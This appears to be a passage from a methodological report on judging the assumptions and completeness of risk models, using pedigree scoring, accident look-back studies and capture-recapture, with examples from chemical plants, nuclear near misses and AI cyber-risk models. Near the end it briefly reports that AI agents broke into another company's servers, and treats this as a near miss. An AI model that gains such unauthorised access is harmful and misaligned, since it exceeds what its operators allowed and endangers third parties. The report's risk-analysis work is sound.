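| Influence on results | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The scorers thought the analyst's views and interests had hardly influenced the first assumption but had strongly influenced the second. They also thought most other analysts would have made the second assumption, which raised its average score enough to keep it off the list of weak links. Someone using that list to look for motivated choices would therefore have missed the clearest candidate.

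Another example is the assumption that changes in the mix of air pollutants would not alter ozone's relative risk. All five scorers called it fictive or speculative, and they thought it largely determined the result. It still averaged 1.4, mainly because the forecasters had few alternatives and their peers would have made the same assumption. The assumption was therefore a reasonable choice, but a reader would still want to know about it.

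One remedy is to grade each assumption by its lowest score, much as Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level among their scenarios. In the ozone case, however, ten of the 14 assumptions averaged 0.2 or less on at least one criterion, so this rule would have flagged most of the list. Reporting the score for the analyst's views and interests separately would be more useful. Only two of the 14 assumptions averaged below 0.5 on that criterion, namely that harm is proportional to the dose and that development is coordinated across Europe.

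High agreement among peers can also be misleading, because they may all have made the same mistake. In the ammonia comparison described earlier, three teams agreed closely because they had all wrongly modelled the release as vapour, and they would have given one another the top score on this criterion.

Another objection is that numbers discourage people from thinking about what an assumption does. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), which draws on the views of machine learning practitioners, argues that checklists and scores in risk assessment tools obscure the consequences of the assumptions behind them. One practitioner, by contrast, wanted software to check every assumption automatically and produce a score. Step 7 of Kloprogge and colleagues' method partly answers the objection by requiring the analyst to explain the alternatives and their effect on the result. An explanation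 such as "If background ozone rises, this forecast is too low" is more useful to a minister than a score of 0.6.

### When scorers disagree

An average score can also describe an opinion that nobody holds. The ozone forecasters assumed that the Dutch health studies they used were adequate for the whole country. The average score on whether this choice depended on the analyst's views and interests was 0.8, but the published spread implies that three people gave it 0 and two gave it 2.

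NUSAP's developers treat such disagreement as information about the uncertainty, so they don't ask the group to agree on a score. They show the range of scores on a kite diagram, which has one axis for each criterion. The area up to the lowest score is green, the area from the lowest to the highest is amber, and the rest is red. For the Dutch health studies, the section for views and interests would be entirely amber. Readers would immediately see that the scorers disagreed, which they can't tell from the figure of 0.8.

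Procedure also affects how much scorers disagree. The ozone group ran out of time after discussing seven assumptions and scored the other seven at home, where the scores varied more. At the same workshop, another group of eight people scored assumptions in a forecast of how climate change would affect the growing season. They did not discuss the criteria one by one, and their scores varied more than the ozone group's. Discussion may have reduced the variation by giving people useful facts or by pressuring them to conform. Kloprogge and colleagues warn facilitators against letting a group settle on a quick consensus. They also recommend a finer scale than 0, 1 and 2, since two people who both mean 0.5 may otherwise write down 0 and 1.

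Stakeholders' views were particularly hard to score. Several participants had no idea what stakeholders would assume, or said it depended on which stakeholders were meant. The simplest solution is to invite some stakeholders to take part. If the subject is too technical for them, they can choose an expert they trust to score on their behalf.

### Scoring one's own work

People who built a model know it best, but they also have a reason to grade it generously. The researchers had interviewed at least two of the eight scorers in the growing-season group as key people from the original calculation. People who know a model well may be lenient even without a conflict of interest. A designer quoted in *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* said that the organisation's machine learning scientists saw little risk in models they found easy to interpret, while more cautious colleagues disagreed.

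The scoring cards at the Dutch workshop included questions about each person's expertise and how involved they had been in that part of the assessment. A reader could use the answers to compare the insiders' scores with everyone else's. A stricter rule would let the modellers explain their choices but leave the scoring to outsiders.

An analyst can also influence the result by choosing how to word and group the assumptions. The growing-season group combined five assumptions about the economy and energy into a broader one, that the chosen scenarios were suitable. Two of the five concerned structural change and energy efficiency, which had come close to the danger zone in the TIMER study. The broader assumption became a weak link, but readers could no longer tell which part of it was weak. The participants had no obvious motive for combining the assumptions, though a company could do the same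 to hide a poor assumption among several good ones.

NUSAP's most basic limit is that a group can score only the assumptions on its list. The workshop participants who returned an evaluation form all felt that they had identified the main assumptions. This is weak evidence that the list was complete, because they would presumably have mentioned any other important assumption they had thought of. Other methods can help find more assumptions to score. For example, applying the HAZOP guide words "other than" to SaferAI's cyber models showed that they assume every attack has a human attacker.

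### Pedigree and AI

No published AI risk model appears to come with pedigree scores. NUSAP net, a website about the method, has pedigree matrices for subjects including research, environmental models, emissions data and radioactive contamination of milk, but none of its most popular matrices is for AI.

The closest proposal is in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), which suggests asking experts for three numbers instead of one probability: how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. The three numbers add up to 1.

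For example, an expert who puts the risk at 25% might assign 0.25 to catastrophe, 0.75 to no catastrophe and 0 to ignorance, thereby claiming complete knowledge. Another might assign 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, admitting almost total ignorance. Both sets of numbers give 25% because the first number is a quarter of the sum of the first two. Lohn's method would let a policymaker see the difference between these experts, which a single probability cannot show. Unlike pedigree scoring, it applies to the expert's overall answer, so it does not show which assumption caused the ignorance.

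#### Three assumptions in the cyber models

Murray and colleagues discuss about 20 limitations of SaferAI's cyber models but don't grade them, so a reader can't easily tell which deserve attention first. The scores below are invented to illustrate how Kloprogge and colleagues' matrix could help, though the reasons for them come mostly from the cyber study.

| Criterion | Benchmark scores stand in for real ability | Each step depends only on the one before it and the benchmark score | Past attacks guide the choice of scenarios |
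|---|---|---|---|
| Situational limitations | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plausibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice space | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement among peers | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement among stakeholders | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Views and interests of the analyst | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Influence on results | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The modellers considered about two dozen benchmarks and kept two. They often rejected a benchmark because it used multiple-choice questions or had another AI system mark the answers. Neither benchmark they kept measures the ability to deceive people, although some of the scenarios depend on phishing. The modellers would have preferred controlled trials of attacks with and without AI, but these are expensive and could not measure AI systems that do not exist yet. Many other researchers also rely on benchmarks, so the assumption scores 2 for agreement among peers. Its influence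 is strong because every estimate of uplift starts from a benchmark score.

In the cyber models, experts estimate the chance of each step of an attack on the assumption that the attacker has completed the previous one, so the steps are not treated as independent. But the models record only whether a step succeeded, not how well it went. Suppose half of attackers break in quietly and half noisily. Quiet attackers have an 80% chance at each of the next two steps, and noisy attackers have 20%. Both steps then succeed in 34% of cases (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²). An expert who gives each step its average chance of 50% gets 25%. To get the right answer, the expert has to realise that an attacker who passed the first of these steps was probably a quiet one. The simplification scores 0 for situational limitations because it makes the experts' job manageable, and 2 for views and interests because there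 is no obvious reason why a particular interest group would prefer it.

The third assumption is the most clearly weak. Modellers could have chosen scenarios in many other ways, such as by the worst possible damage, and people's interests could easily influence the choice. A developer that wanted a low total might prefer to model attacks with a long history, which would exclude attacks that only AI makes possible. A campaigner might prefer to model only the new attacks. The score of 0 means that the choice leaves room for such motives, not that SaferAI had them.

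These scores would be easy to manipulate. If a developer scored its own model and changed the third assumption's 0 for views and interests to a 2, that assumption's average would rise from 0.7 to 1.0, and the second assumption would then have the lowest average. The developer could defend the change by saying that historical data are objective. An outside scorer might reply that choosing to rely on them is still subjective.

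Under step 6, the modellers would repeat the work with an alternative assumption. They could ask a separate group to choose nine scenarios by potential damage, without seeing the original nine, and then model the one or two that differ most from the originals. If those added little to the total, the choice of past attacks would matter less than its score suggests. If one of them added more than the original nine combined, the modellers would have found a much bigger problem than any they could have found by examining their parameter estimates.

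## Can anyone estimate how many scenarios are missing?

Two methods try to estimate how many scenarios are missing, whereas the methods described so far look for particular omissions. In the first, reviewers compare accidents with earlier hazard analyses and count how often the analysts had missed the scenario. In the second, capture-recapture, reviewers use the overlap between lists made by separate teams to estimate how many scenarios all the teams missed. Either method can show that a list has serious gaps, but a low estimate from either is poor evidence that the list is nearly complete.

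### Completeness by number and by risk

Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, defined completeness as either the share of potential sources of risk that an analysis finds or the share of the actual risk it covers, measured as expected loss. These two shares can differ widely. For example, the invented company that missed scenario D listed 75% of the scenarios, but these accounted for only 23% of the expected damage.

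Taylor and colleagues measured completeness at a real methanol recovery plant by counting hazards. A small team carried out a HAZOP, then asked how each step of the operating procedure could go wrong, and finally used checklists. Together, these methods found about 200 hazards from the diagrams. HAZOP alone apparently found 35% of them, although the Indonesian study of eight HAZOP teams quotes 22% for a 1982 study of a distillation unit. Adding the study of operating steps raised the share to 99%. HAZOP missed so many hazards partly because the team used it before anyone had written the operating procedures.

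Engineers found about 20 more hazards only when they started up the plant. For example, one drain would have sprayed hot water at a neighbouring pipe and splashed the operator. These discoveries lowered the estimated completeness of all the work on paper to about 90%. Even that estimate is too high if any hazards remained undiscovered, and Taylor and colleagues wrote their report immediately after start-up. They said only several years of operation could show how well the analysis had worked.

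The start-up checks also revealed that a single electronic fault could open a valve and release boiling methanol. The team had noticed the general problem during the design but recorded it ambiguously and only partly solved it. Anyone calculating the percentage of hazards the team found has to decide whether to count this one.

### What 46 accident reports show

Kaszniak reviewed 46 reports that the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates serious chemical accidents, published between 1998 and 2008. According to *A New Semi-Automated HAZID Method for More Comprehensive Identification of Hazardous Scenarios* (Park, Bansod and colleagues, 2017), Kaszniak linked 21 of the cases directly to hazard analysis. In nine, nobody had done an analysis, in eight, the analysts had not learned from earlier incidents, and in four, they had found no credible scenario.

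So analysts ignored known lessons twice as often as they failed to find a credible scenario. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009), a conference abstract, attributes these failures to analysts continuing to misapply the methods. Reading old incident reports might have helped in more of these cases than a more imaginative search for scenarios.

The same cases can produce very different "miss rates".

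| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| No credible scenario, out of all 46 reports | 9% |
| No credible scenario, out of the 12 cases with an analysis | 33% |
| Ignored lessons or no credible scenario, out of the 21 cases | 57% |
| Ignored lessons or no credible scenario, out of the 12 cases with an analysis | 100% |

The last figure is 100% because Kaszniak's categories contain only failures, so an analysis that identified the right scenario would not be among the 12. Park and colleagues present the 57% as a share of the incidents that had an analysis, but it is 12 of all 21 incidents, nine of which had none.

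### Do analysts find only half of the important scenarios?

In *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018) state that look-back studies commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. Their abstract does not name the studies, and the ones they most likely mean counted different things.

One figure is Kaszniak's 57%, which the same three researchers had helped to report a year earlier. It is a share of accidents, not of scenarios. Taylor and colleagues counted hazards, but only at one plant, and they did not work backwards from accidents.

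Another possible source is Jarvis and Goddard's review of 100 losses of more than $50 million each between 1996 and 2015. *Multi-level Failure, Causality and Hazard Insights via Knowledge Based Systems* (Németh and Cameron, 2018) reports that 48% of the failures were associated with hazard analysis. But it also gives figures of 7% for mechanical integrity failures and 28% for all other failures, so the combined figure should be between 7% and 28%. A failure associated with hazard analysis also doesn't necessarily involve a missing scenario.

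Suokas and Pyy used a more suitable design in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They collected 51 descriptions of disturbances and accidents from seven Finnish process plants, added 18 incidents from a data bank, and used them to evaluate HAZOP and three other methods. Including disturbances matters because major accidents are a small and unusual sample of what goes wrong. Suokas noted in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* that people had seldom evaluated the limits of safety analysis empirically, even as criticism of its omissions grew.

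"Half" is therefore a rough impression from studies of different kinds. Doubling a risk estimate on that basis would be a mistake.

### Why accidents give a distorted sample

A look-back study of accidents can overstate the share of scenarios that analysts missed, because companies usually act on the scenarios analysts find, making those less likely to cause accidents. Suppose analysts find 180 of a plant's 200 dangerous scenarios. Over some period, each of the 20 missed scenarios has a 10% chance of causing an accident, while safeguards reduce the chance to 1% for each of the 180 they found. On average, the missed scenarios will cause 2 accidents and the others will cause 1.8. The missed scenarios would then account for about 53% of the accidents in the study, even though analysts missed only 10% of the scenarios.

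Accident samples can also make an analysis look better than it was. A missed scenario that happens once in 10,000 years will probably not appear in a ten-year sample, even if it accounts for most of the expected damage.

It can also be hard to say whether analysts missed an accident. *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* (Baybutt, 2003) gives ten reasons why a scenario might be absent from an analysis, including a deliberately limited scope and a physical effect that nobody knew about. In one example, a team recommends a barrier to stop vehicles from hitting a pipe, but the barrier doesn't protect the pipe from objects that fall from a lift. The team considered a broken pipe but not this cause. Baybutt concludes that an accident doesn't automatically show that analysts should have foreseen it. Baybutt has some reason to be generous to analysts, because Baybutt's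 company works on such analyses and the paper is partly about lawsuits, and a victim's lawyer might call the same missing scenario a clear omission.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they can test a risk model sooner. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which the Lewis group's review helped prompt. Its analysts enter an event at a real plant, such as a failed pump, into a risk model of that plant. They then calculate the probability that the event would have led to reactor core damage. An event generally counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million.

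In an invented example, a model includes an accident in which a reactor loses its normal water supply (once in ten years), a relief valve then sticks open (one time in 50), and the operators misunderstand the problem (one time in 20). The modelled frequency of the accident is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.0001 a year. The first two failures should happen together about once in 500 reactor-years. If they have happened three times in that period, the model may be underestimating the risk by a factor of three. This evidence is available before any accident happens, but it isn't strong, because three or more such events would occur about 8% of the time even if the model were correct.

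A near miss that matches no path in the model also reveals an omission. Pasman and Rogers recommend learning from near misses and upsets for this reason, and because new scenarios develop as a plant changes.

The weakness is that the probability of the remaining steps comes from the model being tested. If the model leaves out the possibility that operators shut off the emergency water, it will make a near miss like the one at Davis-Besse look less serious than it was. A plant's owner also has a reason to argue for a low probability.

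### Estimating from the overlap between two lists

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch a second group. If most of the second group have marks, the population is probably not much larger than the number already caught.

The same reasoning applies to scenarios. If two teams list n₁ and n₂ scenarios and have m in common, then

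estimated total = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose the first team lists 40 scenarios and the second lists 30, with 20 in common. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, so it seems to find two-thirds of all the scenarios. Its 40 scenarios would then be two-thirds of the total, which gives 60. The combined list has 50, so about 10 are missing.

The result depends heavily on the overlap.

| Scenarios in common | Combined list | Estimated total | Apparently missing |
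|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45 | 48 | 3 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 15 | 55 | 80 | 25 |
| 10 | 60 | 120 | 60 |

The formula assumes that the teams work independently. If shared training leads them to the same scenarios and raises the overlap from 20 to 25, only three scenarios appear to be missing. If the teams have different specialities, the overlap shrinks and the estimate may be much too high.

In Process Improvement Institute's comparison of two HAZOP teams, each team missed 5% of the major scenarios the other found, so the formula estimates that the two together missed only about one in 400. But the true share could be far higher if the teams had learned the method in the same way, because they may then have had the same blind spots.

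The formula also assumes that every scenario is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 150 scenarios. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 50 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 100 obscure ones. On average, each team lists 50, and 33 appear on both lists. The formula estimates a total of 76, which implies that only nine are missing from the combined list of 67. The actual number missing is 83, even though the teams worked independently. Scenarios that neither team could have thought of don't affect the estimate.

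### Tests where the true number was known

Software engineers have tested the method by having several people inspect the same document for mistakes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used inspections by professionals at a NASA centre. Six to eight people had inspected each document, which described what a piece of software should do and contained 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers made an estimate from every possible pair of inspectors, every group of three and so on, and compared each estimate with the true number of defects.

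| Version of the method | Typical error with two inspectors | Typical error with three |
|---|---|---|
| All defects equally easy to find, all inspectors equally good | 36% too low | 28% too low |
| Inspectors differ in ability | 45% too low | 34% too low |
| Defects differ in difficulty | 52% too low | 28% too low |

The errors in the table are medians. The second row is closest to the simple formula above. If the estimate of 60 scenarios were 45% too low, the true total would be about 109, and 59 would be missing instead of 10.

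Briand and colleagues judged no version of capture-recapture accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Some other versions were less biased on average but occasionally made extreme errors, including one estimate that was 15 times the true number. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* describes such errors as a known weakness that can discourage people from using the method.

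Briand and colleagues tried multiplying each estimate by a correction factor based on past errors, for teams of two and three inspectors. This improved the average, but estimates that had been far too low usually stayed too low, and those that had been nearly right became too high. The direction of the error is also uncertain. They cite an experiment on computer code in which the estimates were consistently too high, apparently because the inspectors had already found almost everything.

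Researchers also disagree about which formula to use. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* favours a different family of estimators from the one Briand and colleagues recommend, and reports that its preferred family needs the fewest inspectors. An analyst who wants a particular answer could try several formulas and report the result closest to it.

These tests may overstate the method's accuracy, because a "known" defect is one that somebody has already found. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, Walia and Carver (2008) argue that the method also needs testing on naturally occurring defects before people rely on it in real projects. Tests with deliberately planted defects can be even more misleading. Briand and colleagues cite a 1984 warning that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones.

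Asking the inspectors for an estimate may work better than using the formulas. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors estimated what share of the defects they had found, and the median error was zero. People did much worse in the experiment with the car that would not start. The inspectors had just searched for defects themselves, while the people in the car experiment had only looked at somebody else's diagram. But the median error can be zero even when many estimates are far too high or too low, and an outsider can't check a guess the way they can check an overlap.

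### Would either method work for AI?

Checking a scenario list against past incidents is difficult because public databases of AI incidents are young and the worst harms have never happened. A developer could still measure how well its risk model covers common, less serious harms by keeping dated copies of its scenario list and comparing each new incident with the version in force at the time. If 12 of a year's 40 incidents matched no scenario, the list would clearly be incomplete. The developer could increase the number of matches without improving the risk model by writing scenarios as vague as "criminals misuse the system". To prevent this, an outsider could count a match only if the scenario named the right kind of actor, failure and harm.

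Developers could also use near misses. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, every developer with similar agents could have checked whether its own risk model included that path. Calculating how close an incident came to catastrophe would be much harder, because that requires a trustworthy model of the remaining steps.

Capture-recapture doesn't need past accidents, since teams can list harms that have never happened. But AI risk experts often read the same papers and know the same famous examples, so their lists will overlap for reasons unrelated to completeness. Using two language models as the teams could be worse, because they may have learned from much of the same text. The AI system being assessed must also stay the same while the teams work. If it gains access to email after the first team has finished, the second team will be looking for a different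 set of scenarios.

AI scenarios are also hard to count. GPT-4o listed 1,159 hazards for the walking app, which the researchers reduced to 50 by merging similar ones. Even experts comparing short lists have this problem. For the two lists in the study of automatic brakes, the formula gives a total of about 36 or 42, depending on which list the matches are counted from.

This leaves plenty of room for an analyst with a stake in the answer to skew it. A developer could brief both teams together and count loosely similar scenarios as matches, which would make the list look nearly complete. A campaigner could choose teams with little in common and count every difference in wording as a new scenario, which would make the list look far from complete. It would help to have someone with no stake in the result set the matching rules before seeing the lists, and to publish the lists afterwards, which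 the organisers of the ammonia exercise did not do.

### What an estimate could support

A high estimate of missing scenarios is a good reason to keep searching, once someone has checked that the low overlap between the teams' lists doesn't just reflect different wording or specialities. Teams with the same blind spots would produce a low estimate even if many scenarios were missing, so a low estimate doesn't justify stopping the search.

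Separate estimates for different kinds of scenario can show where to search for missing ones. Briand and colleagues cite simulations in which grouping similar defects improved the results. The table divides the scenarios from the first example by severity.

| | First team | Second team | In common | Estimated total | Apparently missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 12 | 10 | 4 | 30 | 12 |
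| Minor | 28 | 20 | 16 | 35 | 3 |
| All together | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 10 |

The overall estimate of ten missing scenarios is misleading, because the teams largely agree about minor harms but seem to have missed 12 of the 30 severe scenarios. The estimate of 12 is very uncertain, since the teams have only four severe scenarios in common, but it would still make sense to spend the next week looking for more severe scenarios.

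None of these figures can be used to correct the model's estimate of total risk. Twelve missing scenarios might add 1% to the expected damage or multiply it by ten, and the overlap between two lists doesn't show which.
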